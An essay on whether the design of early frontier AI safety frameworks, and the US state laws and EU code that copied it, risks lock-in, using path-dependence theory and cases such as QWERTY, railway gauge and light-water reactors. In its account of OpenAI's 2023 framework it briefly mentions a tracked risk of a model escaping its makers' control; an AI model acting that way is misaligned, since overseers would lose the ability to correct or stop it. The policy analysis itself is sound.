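# Lock-in and path dependence from early frontier AI safety frameworks

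## The first safety frameworks and how their design entered law

A frontier AI safety framework is a document published by a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It states which severe risks the company tests its models for, which results would trigger action, and what the company will do in response. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025.

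The early frameworks shared a basic design. They assessed individual models, placed the main test before release, focused on capabilities relevant to weapons, and left the final judgment to the company. Legislators in three US states, the drafters of a European code of practice and the sponsors of a bill in Congress have since adopted much of this design. The worry about lock-in is that it will become too hard to replace before better designs appear. This worry draws on the more general idea of path dependence, which is that the order of early events can decide where a process ends up, regardless of the merits of the options.

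### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them.

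Nobody can test that directly, so the developer uses proxies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials to assess how much access to the model helped novices. It also measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, an open biology benchmark. Anthropic then has to decide whether such results together show that the model has crossed the threshold.

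If they do, the policy requires a matching set of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model. Others restrict what customers can get out of the model once it is on sale. A developer that cannot put the safeguards in place in time is supposed to hold back, and METR lists Anthropic among the companies whose policies set conditions for halting both deployment and further development. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

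Other developers set a similar threshold in different words. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI. Each company chooses its own baseline, which matters because the more help the baseline already includes, the less a new model appears to add.

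### September 2023 to May 2024

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates the first version of the policy to 19 September 2023. That version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Anthropic conceded that the analogy was weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens while the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. The company would therefore have to act on many provisions before it could reasonably specify others, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It chose not to define all the later levels because it expected such definitions to become outdated.

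So Anthropic presented the first framework as provisional. In its announcement, it also said it hoped the policy would usefully inspire policymakers and other companies. It credited ARC Evals, since renamed METR, with originating the approach.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a 27-page document built around a matrix in which OpenAI would score a model as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, once before applying safeguards and once after. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

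Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the later version that METR quotes, Google DeepMind derives these levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then determining the smallest set of capabilities the model would need for each.

In the same month, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more have joined since. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and placed the commitments among the lightest-touch instruments it examined. CSIS suggests this is because governments probably negotiated the text with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Even so, a much larger group had now publicly promised to publish frameworks,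 which only three developers had done before.

### Four shared features, with early exceptions

OpenAI's 2023 framework shows all four features of the 2023–2024 design fairly clearly. It treated each model separately, with a team assessing "each new model" and assigning it a level of risk (Dawn, 2023). The main restriction applied at release, which required a score of medium or below. Two of the four risk categories concerned weapons in a broad sense, one covering large-scale cyberattacks and the other help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

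The article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a decision process that is entirely internal to OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints for one-year terms, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive can override the group, and the board of directors can overrule the chief executive.

The focus on weapons has lasted. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover biological or chemical weapons in some form (Cohere's is the exception), and the other most common threat models are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The frameworks were never uniform, though. Only nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks give more weight to risks in particular fields of use.

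The early texts also departed from the design in several places, most clearly on timing, and these departures matter for any claim about what later laws inherited. OpenAI's bar on developing a model further once it scored critical makes sense only if someone tests the model before it is finished. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so the promise covered training too. METR likewise finds that developers typically schedule evaluations during training and after deployment as well as before it. "Testing before release" therefore describes when the main check was due, but the companies said they would test at other times too.

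OpenAI's other two categories, persuasion and autonomy, covered risks beyond weapons. Persuasion meant a model's power to influence human behaviour, and autonomy included a model escaping its makers' control. OpenAI also promised to keep searching for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The second version of the framework was somewhat narrower, with three tracked categories listed in METR's table: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

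Some limits on developers' judgment were weaker. METR has since noted that all three policies in its first comparison, from August 2024, expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. This did not oblige companies to submit to such oversight, and they kept the final decision. They also kept the power to change the rules, since all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly, most drastically in February 2026.

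### From company documents to law

Legislators had more demanding options. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models and placed duties on computing cluster operators and auditors. CSIS compared nine instruments: SB 1047, five other state bills, the European code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. It found that the most demanding versions failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. All nine include four duties: write a safety framework, assess the model's risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, redacted if necessary.

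California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties, and its final text adopted California's test for which developers it covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

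Illinois SB 315 follows the same structure and adds a requirement for third-party evaluation, which California and New York both dropped during drafting. It was enacted in 2026. A CSIS analysis that runs to June lists it as recently approved, and by July congressional sponsors were counting it among the state statutes that a federal law would displace.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The code is voluntary, but it spells out in detail the broadly worded duties of the EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding law.

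The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, would require published frameworks and annual compliance audits. The very largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by government to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

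The federal bill has changed since July without advancing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December possible, but accounts from late November describe redrafting instead. Trahan released a summary of a new version on 19 November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the text was still unreleased. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas the bill covers. Trahan's revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

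Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced. Quick passage looks unlikely. At a 1 December panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a Utah legislator and the director of a privacy organisation both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

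These instruments borrow some features of the company design more than others. The borrowing is clearest in the threshold language. SB 53 and the European code both direct developers to define capability levels and measure models against them, as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun doing in 2023. The federal bill goes further and directs developers to build "widely-accepted" industry approaches and best practices into their frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

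The instruments differ from the companies' frameworks in other ways. The European code covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, Illinois brings in outside evaluators, and the federal bill as introduced would cover a developer's internal use of its own models and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

### The argument for worrying

Stated in full, the case for concern about lock-in has four premises.

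1. The 2023–2024 design has identifiable flaws.
2. Laws and technical standards copy the design.
3. Copying makes the design costly to revise.
4. Governments and developers would otherwise adopt better designs.

If all four premises hold, the public is left with weaker protection than it could have had, for longer than anyone intended. The conclusion depends on all four, and critics of the argument differ on which they reject.

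The claim that the first frameworks are flawed is about how well they fit present and future systems, so it can be true even if they were well made. Testing models at the point of release might have been the best available choice in 2023 and still have become a poor one as developers began to rely on unreleased models for their own work.

Laws can copy the design of the early frameworks to different degrees. A statute can require a developer to have a framework with thresholds, or it can set the thresholds itself. SB 53 does the former, so a California developer can change its framework's contents without waiting for the legislature, but it must still have a framework that includes thresholds. Anyone who says the law has copied the design should specify whether they mean the document or its contents.

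The frameworks have been easy to revise as voluntary company policies, and Anthropic's changelog lists four revisions in under two and a half years. If the lock-in argument is right, the design will no longer be easy to revise once a statute refers to it, auditors learn to check it and compliance departments organise themselves around it.

The last premise is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. The persistence of SB 53 would be a loss if the realistic alternative was a better-designed law, but it might be a gain if the alternative was no law at all. SB 1047 could support either view. It shows that a different design was available, but it failed before SB 53 existed, so SB 53 could not have blocked it.

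Advisers to California had raised the general problem before the state passed the first of these laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three California academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June, about three months before he signed SB 53. The third of its eight principles is that early choices in design and governance can create "enduring path dependencies", and the report uses the history of the internet as evidence.

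They stated this as a general principle and took no position on any particular bill. They argued that because early choices last, developers and policymakers should assess risks at the outset, rather than wait, and build safety into those choices. They also asked for a way to update the numerical thresholds that determine whom a law covers and, where necessary, to replace the metric itself.

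## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Economists have argued about path dependence since the 1980s. They accept that early choices often last, but disagree about how often people stay with a choice that they could profitably replace. The answer affects how seriously to take the California report's warning.

### Persistence, good choices and lock-in

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. Explaining that outcome then requires knowing the history as well as present costs and preferences.

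Railway gauge, the width between the rails, is a good example. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, traces the gauge on more than half of the world's railway routes to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for that contract had proposed a gauge nine and a half inches wider, and engineers since then have usually favoured a wider one than Stephenson's.

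New railway lines benefited from using the same gauge as the lines they joined, because trains could then run straight through. This is an example of increasing returns, where a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. Converting an existing railway also carries a switching cost, which is whatever people must spend or give up to move from one rule, standard or technology to another. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways, which have their own gauge. Lock-in occurs when the people who could change a choice find the switching cost too high, even when a better option exists.

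Lock-in is a stronger claim than persistence. A factory may keep using an outdated machine because it has already paid for it, but that reason disappears when the machine wears out. Stephenson's railway gauge, by contrast, is still in use even though none of the track or rolling stock of his day is. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) draws a similar line between the unremarkable observation that some things are durable and the stronger claim that people are stuck with choices that no longer suit them. A statute can persist in the weaker sense simply because no legislator has got round to amending it.

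Some choices also last because they are still good ones. If Stephenson's gauge had been the best width, its survival would be no cause for concern, even though it began with one man's experience on a coal tramway. Longevity is therefore poor evidence of lock-in. A claim of lock-in has to identify a better alternative and what stops people from switching to it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

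Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how a run of chance events could commit a whole market to one option. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes one permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Puffert's version of the model uses payoffs that start at 10 for the preferred technology and 8 for the other, and rise by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions, or 0.1 for each:

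| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |

At first everyone follows their own preference. Someone who prefers B chooses A only when A's popularity outweighs the gap of 2 between the starting payoffs. Each adoption adds 0.1 to an option's payoff, so A must be ahead by more than 20. Once A leads by 21, people of both types choose A, each choice adds to its lead, and nobody ever chooses B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead.

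Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if by a coin toss. This is a random walk, and the points where it ends, plus and minus 21, are called absorbing barriers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that the walk is certain to hit one of them eventually. The average number of steps a fair walk takes to get a given distance from its start, in either direction, is the square of that distance, so the market locks in after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions.

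Neither technology has an advantage at the start, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Suppose instead that A starts with a lead of 10, less than half the lead of 21 it needs to lock the market in. Each step is equally likely to go either way, so A's average lead at the end is still 10. If p is A's chance of winning, then 21p − 21(1 − p) = 10, which gives p = 31/42, or about 74 percent.

The same people with the same preferences can produce different outcomes depending on the order in which they choose. Suppose there are 42 adopters, of whom 21 prefer A and 21 prefer B. If those who prefer A all choose first, A builds up a lead of 21, and the other 21 then choose A as well. If those who prefer B choose first, all 42 choose B. If the two types alternate, the market splits evenly.

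These results depend on the numbers chosen. If each adoption added 0.2 instead of 0.1, the barriers would be at 11 and lock-in would take 121 adoptions on average. At 0.05, it would take 1,681. The balance of opinion matters even more. If 51 percent of arrivals preferred A, its chance of winning from a level start would be about 70 percent, and if 55 percent did, it would be over 98 percent. Accidents of timing therefore decide the outcome only when support for the two options is close to even.

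In this first example neither technology is better for everyone, so there is no clear sense in which the market can go wrong. Arthur's second example, in which all adopters are alike, shows that it can. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff grows three times as fast with adoption and would exceed A's once more than 30 people had adopted B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and no one ever adopts B.

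In this second example, A wins whatever the order of arrival, so chance plays no part. A footnote in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis) points out that this is lock-in without path dependence. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Limits on budget, space or time can also make early choices matter, because choosing one thing leaves less room for another. Arthur's earlier draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), had noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out.

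### The QWERTY keyboard

David's own example was the typewriter. Christopher Sholes spent six years from 1867 improving a machine whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming, and mechanics at Remington nearly finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines without typebars did not jam this way, so their makers could arrange the keys more sensibly. One layout, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

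In David's account, touch typing gave QWERTY its decisive advantage. The method appeared in the late 1880s, and people learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices that bought QWERTY machines could find trained typists, and typists who learned QWERTY could find work. Because rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

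David identified three conditions behind this result: the parts of the system (the keyboard and the typist's memory) had to fit together, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and the investment in skills was hard to reverse. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise prematurely on "the wrong system".

David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from a rival keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, add that a Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised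 the Navy study, which they describe as transparently rigged.

The critics weakened David's claim that QWERTY is inefficient more than they weakened his history. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while Donald Norman, an ergonomics expert, estimates about 10 percent. Puffert accepts that retraining everyone would cost more than it gained, but he notes that the critics never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but did not show that any did so when it mattered. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. On balance, QWERTY is plausibly a case of path dependence, though it is a poor example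 of a costly mistake.

Some experimental evidence also supports the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 article in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used laboratory experiments to test whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product. They found no case of it. This counts against the idea that markets easily get stuck with inferior products, though people in a laboratory do not have years of training or equipment to give up.

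### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think the whole literature mixes up three different claims, which they call degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it, and changing course now would cost more than it is worth.
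- **Third degree.** People know, or knew at the time, of a better option that they could feasibly have reached, and they still fail to take it.

They regard only the third as an error in any useful sense, because only it has a remedy. They also expect it to be rare. In Arthur's second example, anyone who knew that B would eventually pay more could buy the rights to it, subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. If the adopters themselves could see that many others would follow, they would choose B without a subsidy. The market's choice of A is a third-degree error only if somebody knows that B is better and nobody finds a way to profit from knowing it. If nobody knows, a market that settles on A is at most a second-degree case.

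Puffert replies that people lack foresight when a technology is new. Railway builders in the 1830s, for example, did not know that their local lines would later form national networks. He adds that David and Arthur never claimed that escape was easy, since they used "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that no one can readily remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis use the word more strictly, for cases where people know of something better and the cost of switching is not high. Some of the dispute is therefore about definitions, so the two sides can disagree about whether a given case is lock-in or ordinary bad luck.

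On this scale, the design of the first AI safety frameworks would be at most a second-degree problem if its faults became visible only later. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could not yet specify many of its own provisions. The design would become a third-degree problem once legislators or developers knew of a better one, would gain more than they lost by switching to it, and still did not switch. Only a third-degree problem gives anyone a reason to act now, since a second-degree problem is at most a reason to be more careful with the next choice.

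Britain's coal wagons come closer to third-degree path dependence than QWERTY does. British railways kept hauling very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The economic historian Van Vleck defended them as suited to small deliveries, but Puffert gives more weight to later work by Scott, who found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and yielded a social return of about 24 percent. However, collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and a railway that modernised would save little until most of the old wagons were gone.

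Regulation made this worse. In the nineteenth century the government had legally protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the same rules obliged railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The wagons were replaced only after the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Puffert is not certain that the case qualifies as third-degree, because Scott did not ask what changing the law earlier would have cost. The case does show that a rule can outlast its sensible original purpose and keep an inefficient system in place.

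### Waiting for someone else to switch

The owners and railways in that case disagreed about who should pay. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that a group can also get stuck when every member wants to switch. If firms have the same preferences and know it, they switch together. They can get stuck when each firm is unsure how much the others want to switch. A firm that strongly prefers the new standard will switch regardless, and others may follow, but a firm that only mildly prefers it will wait to see whether another goes first. If every firm has only a mild preference, none of them switches, an outcome Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

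Suppose two firms would each gain 3 by switching together, but a firm that switched alone would lose 5. Switching first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other firm will follow is above 5 in 8. If each firm thinks the chance is one half, neither will switch, although both would be better off if they switched together.

When firms all want a new standard but each is waiting for the others to switch, the problem is easy to fix because they only need to find out what the others want. Communication helps less when some firms prefer the old standard. The same distinction matters for lock-in of AI rules. If states or developers fail to change because each is waiting for the others, a joint announcement or a federal law could get them all to change at once, but talking will not be enough if some of them benefit from the existing design.

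### From technology to law

David (1994) extended his argument from machines to organisations in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* Shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. The codes and channels an organisation uses to pass on information resemble long-lived equipment, because people have to invest in learning them and cannot easily use them for anything else. A reporting format can likewise take effort to learn and be hard to use for other purposes, just as a keyboard can.

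The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns should be at least as strong in politics as in markets. Political choices usually depend on what others do, and those who win power can use it to change the rules in their favour. Mistakes are also harder to detect, because politics has no equivalent of profit and loss, and few politicians are still in office when the long-term results arrive. Many institutions are hard to change by design. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's related point that the parties to a political bargain may deliberately make it hard to alter so that neither side can back out. This rigidity may be worth accepting to get an agreement.

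American health insurance is an example of this process. Page, drawing on the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history, recounts that President Franklin Roosevelt's government introduced public pensions but not national health care. Wage controls in the Second World War then stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so many offered health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and an industry grew up to serve employers instead of individuals. Employer-based insurance has remained in place long after the wage controls ended.

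Courts depend on the past more directly, because judges in common-law systems are supposed to follow earlier decisions. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in 2001 that the order in which cases arrive therefore matters, because an early ruling narrows what later courts can decide. Page writes that precedent gives early decisions extra weight, which changes the odds of later decisions without fixing them, and courts do overturn past rulings. The same reasoning applies to a new AI statute once courts begin to interpret it, but not to the legislature that wrote it, which is free to ignore what earlier legislatures decided.

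Even Liebowitz and Margolis are more cautious about law than about markets, and they are less confident that law escapes path dependence where new law grows out of old. Nobody can get rich by selling a better statute as an entrepreneur can by selling a better product. They do cite one reassuring study, in which Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein looked at how US states adopted statutes for limited liability companies. The states converged strongly on uniform provisions, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. AI law is in a similar situation, with several states legislating on the same subject in quick succession, and the study suggests that being first does not guarantee being copied.

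Institutions can also change a good deal without anyone repealing them. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's 2010 work on gradual institutional change describes three ways this happens, alongside outright replacement. In layering, lawmakers add new rules to the old ones, much as Illinois kept California's framework requirement and added third-party evaluation. In drift, a rule's text stays the same, but its effect changes because circumstances do. A duty that applies at release would drift if developers began doing most of their riskier work with unreleased models. In conversion, people put an existing rule to a new use. A court might use a safety framework that a company published for transparency to judge whether the company had been negligent.

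Counting a statute's amendments cannot settle whether it is locked in. The statute may come to do something quite different, for better or worse, even if its wording has not changed for ten years, and it may keep its original design even if legislators amend it every year.

### Where Arthur's model fits legislatures badly

Arthur simplified heavily, as he acknowledged in his 1983 draft. He assumed an unlimited number of adopters who cannot wait, bargain or reconsider, and two technologies that nobody owns or promotes. A legislature differs in every respect, and some of these differences make lock-in more likely while others make it less likely.

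With the payoffs in Arthur's first example, lock-in takes hundreds of adoptions, and the United States has only fifty states. But each adoption may matter far more in law than in a consumer market. If each additional statute added 1 to the value of a design instead of 0.1, lock-in would require a lead of three adoptions and take nine adoptions on average. Whether California, New York and Illinois amount to a trivial lead or a decisive one depends on how much each statute adds to a design's value, which nobody has measured.

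Legislatures also hold hearings and study each other's laws, and they can look ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis expect this kind of foresight and coordination to prevent bad outcomes. But looking ahead can also speed up lock-in. Arthur thought that when adopters care about what others will choose later, the belief that one option will win can be self-fulfilling. A state that expects Congress to adopt California's approach has a reason to adopt it first, whatever its merits. Legislators may also copy each other because they are unsure what works.

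The largest difference is that a legislature can repeal what it has passed, whereas Arthur's adopters choose once. In his model, small taxes or subsidies cannot undo lock-in because the leader's advantage grows with every adoption. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations in which even very large changes in the strength of this effect usually failed to dislodge the leader. They argue that escape requires a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decision-making. Nationalisation ended the lock-in of the coal wagons.

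Politics is not an outside force for a law, though, because the people who would have to repeal it work in the same institution that passed it and answer to many of the same interests. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff accept that political decisions can become locked in together with markets or technologies. So even when a legislature has the formal power to repeal a law, doing so can be politically difficult. Repeal may be easy for a recent statute with few defenders, and much harder for one that has gained defenders among auditors, specialist lawyers and companies that have already paid to comply.

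### Four tests for lock-in

The theory yields four tests for a claim that some feature of AI governance has become locked in.

1. **A better rival is available.** There has to be a specific alternative that would work better and that a legislature or developer could realistically adopt. Otherwise the existing design may simply be a good choice that has lasted, or the best that anyone has found so far.

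2. **Staying pays more as adoption grows.** Each new law, auditor or company that uses the design should make it more attractive to the next. If the benefit of staying does not grow with adoption, the design may be persisting only because replacing it takes effort.

3. **Those who decide would lose by switching.** The loss might be money, votes or a bargain that took years to reach, but it has to fall on the people with the power to change the rule, or on others who can put pressure on them. If the decision-makers would all gain and are merely waiting for each other, the problem is excess inertia, and better communication may solve it.

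4. **Early order, not merit, explains the outcome.** A different sequence of events should have been able to produce a different design. If most legislators would have chosen this one anyway, they may still find it hard to leave, but its early start is not the reason they have it. The most useful evidence would come from governments that wrote their rules before they could see anyone else's, because if they arrived at the same design independently, the order of events probably mattered little.

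## Light-water reactors and the licensing of other designs

Nuclear power offers two possible cases of lock-in, one in the technology and one in the law. Engineers were developing several kinds of reactor in the 1950s, and the light-water reactor came to dominate. US regulators later wrote their design criteria around it, so developers of other reactors had to work out with the regulator which criteria applied to each design. Cost, weak demand and the light-water reactor's existing lead also held other designs back, so the case is a warning about AI rules only to the extent that the law itself did.

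### How light water got ahead

Splitting atoms releases neutrons and heat. Most reactors need a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and all power reactors need a coolant to carry away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Canada's reactors use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets them run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. Britain and France began with gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors, and some other designs are cooled by liquid sodium.

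Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used this history to illustrate Arthur's model of competing technologies. He argued that light water came to dominate despite being inferior, largely because the US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched.

Early cost studies had not shown any one design to be clearly cheapest. In a 1954 summary that Cowan cites, Theodore Stern put the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder, 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. The boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors are the two main light-water types. Stern cautioned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

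The Navy wanted an engine that could drive a submarine underwater without air. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, chose pressurised water while some of the comparative studies were still unfinished. He had some evidence for this choice. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that the sodium-cooled reactor on the submarine USS Seawolf offered superior characteristics but was less reliable. The naval programme then shaped civilian power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw reactor development, wanted more research before anyone built the Shippingport power station, but it lost the argument. Rickover saw the station partly as a way to gain knowledge for a future aircraft carrier.

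By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric had completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. Cowan cites Martin Zimmerman's estimate that finishing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent and finishing a second cut it by a further 4 percent. On those figures, a design with two completed plants was roughly 15 percent cheaper to build than an equally good design with none.

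Subsidies and pricing widened the lead. The US government subsidised only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. The two manufacturers also sold plants on turnkey contracts, which fixed the price in advance and left the manufacturer to pay for any overrun. General Electric's Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, was to supply electricity at 4 mills, 60 percent below what the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. US utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. American and European buyers were then reassured by each other's orders.

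These buyers were relying on performance that nobody had yet demonstrated. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. The 1960s reactor market fits Arthur's point about self-fulfilling expectations well.

Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is harder to establish. In international data up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better on average, but the figures do not adjust for differences in national regulation. Heavy water still comes out ahead when the data are averaged by country, but by much less, mainly because light-water reactors did very well in Belgium and Sweden. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have produced the largest net benefit if it had been the one to survive, and nobody can observe that benefit for a design that never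 received comparable investment.

### Design criteria for water-cooled plants

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its general design criteria in February 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50), which governs reactor licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the criteria when it took over licensing in 1975. US utilities had been ordering light-water plants for years before 1971, so the criteria cannot explain why those reactors became dominant. At most, they explain why it was hard for other designs to return to the market.

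For a water-cooled plant the criteria are minimum requirements. For any other plant they are only guidance, but the applicant must still submit a set of "principal design criteria" and show that they are adequate. J.N. Sorensen went through all 55 general criteria for the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety in NRC's *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B* (2002), and found that slightly more than half could apply to reactors that do not use light water. The others needed changes or replacement:

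- **Containment.** Criterion 16 calls for an "essentially leak-tight" containment, which advocates of some gas-cooled designs consider unnecessary.
- **Emergency cooling.** Criteria 35 to 43 cover emergency core cooling and the removal of heat and radioactive material from the containment. Sorensen thought they certainly did not apply to all reactors as written.
- **Coolant boundary.** Criteria 30 to 32 protect the pressurised boundary around the coolant. In some reactors other interfaces matter too, such as the heat exchangers where liquid metal passes close to water.

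The last example points to a safety problem as well as a paperwork one. Sorensen warned that criteria written for one technology may direct attention to phenomena that matter less in another, and not to those that matter more. A developer could therefore spend heavily on meeting the criteria and still neglect its reactor's main hazards.

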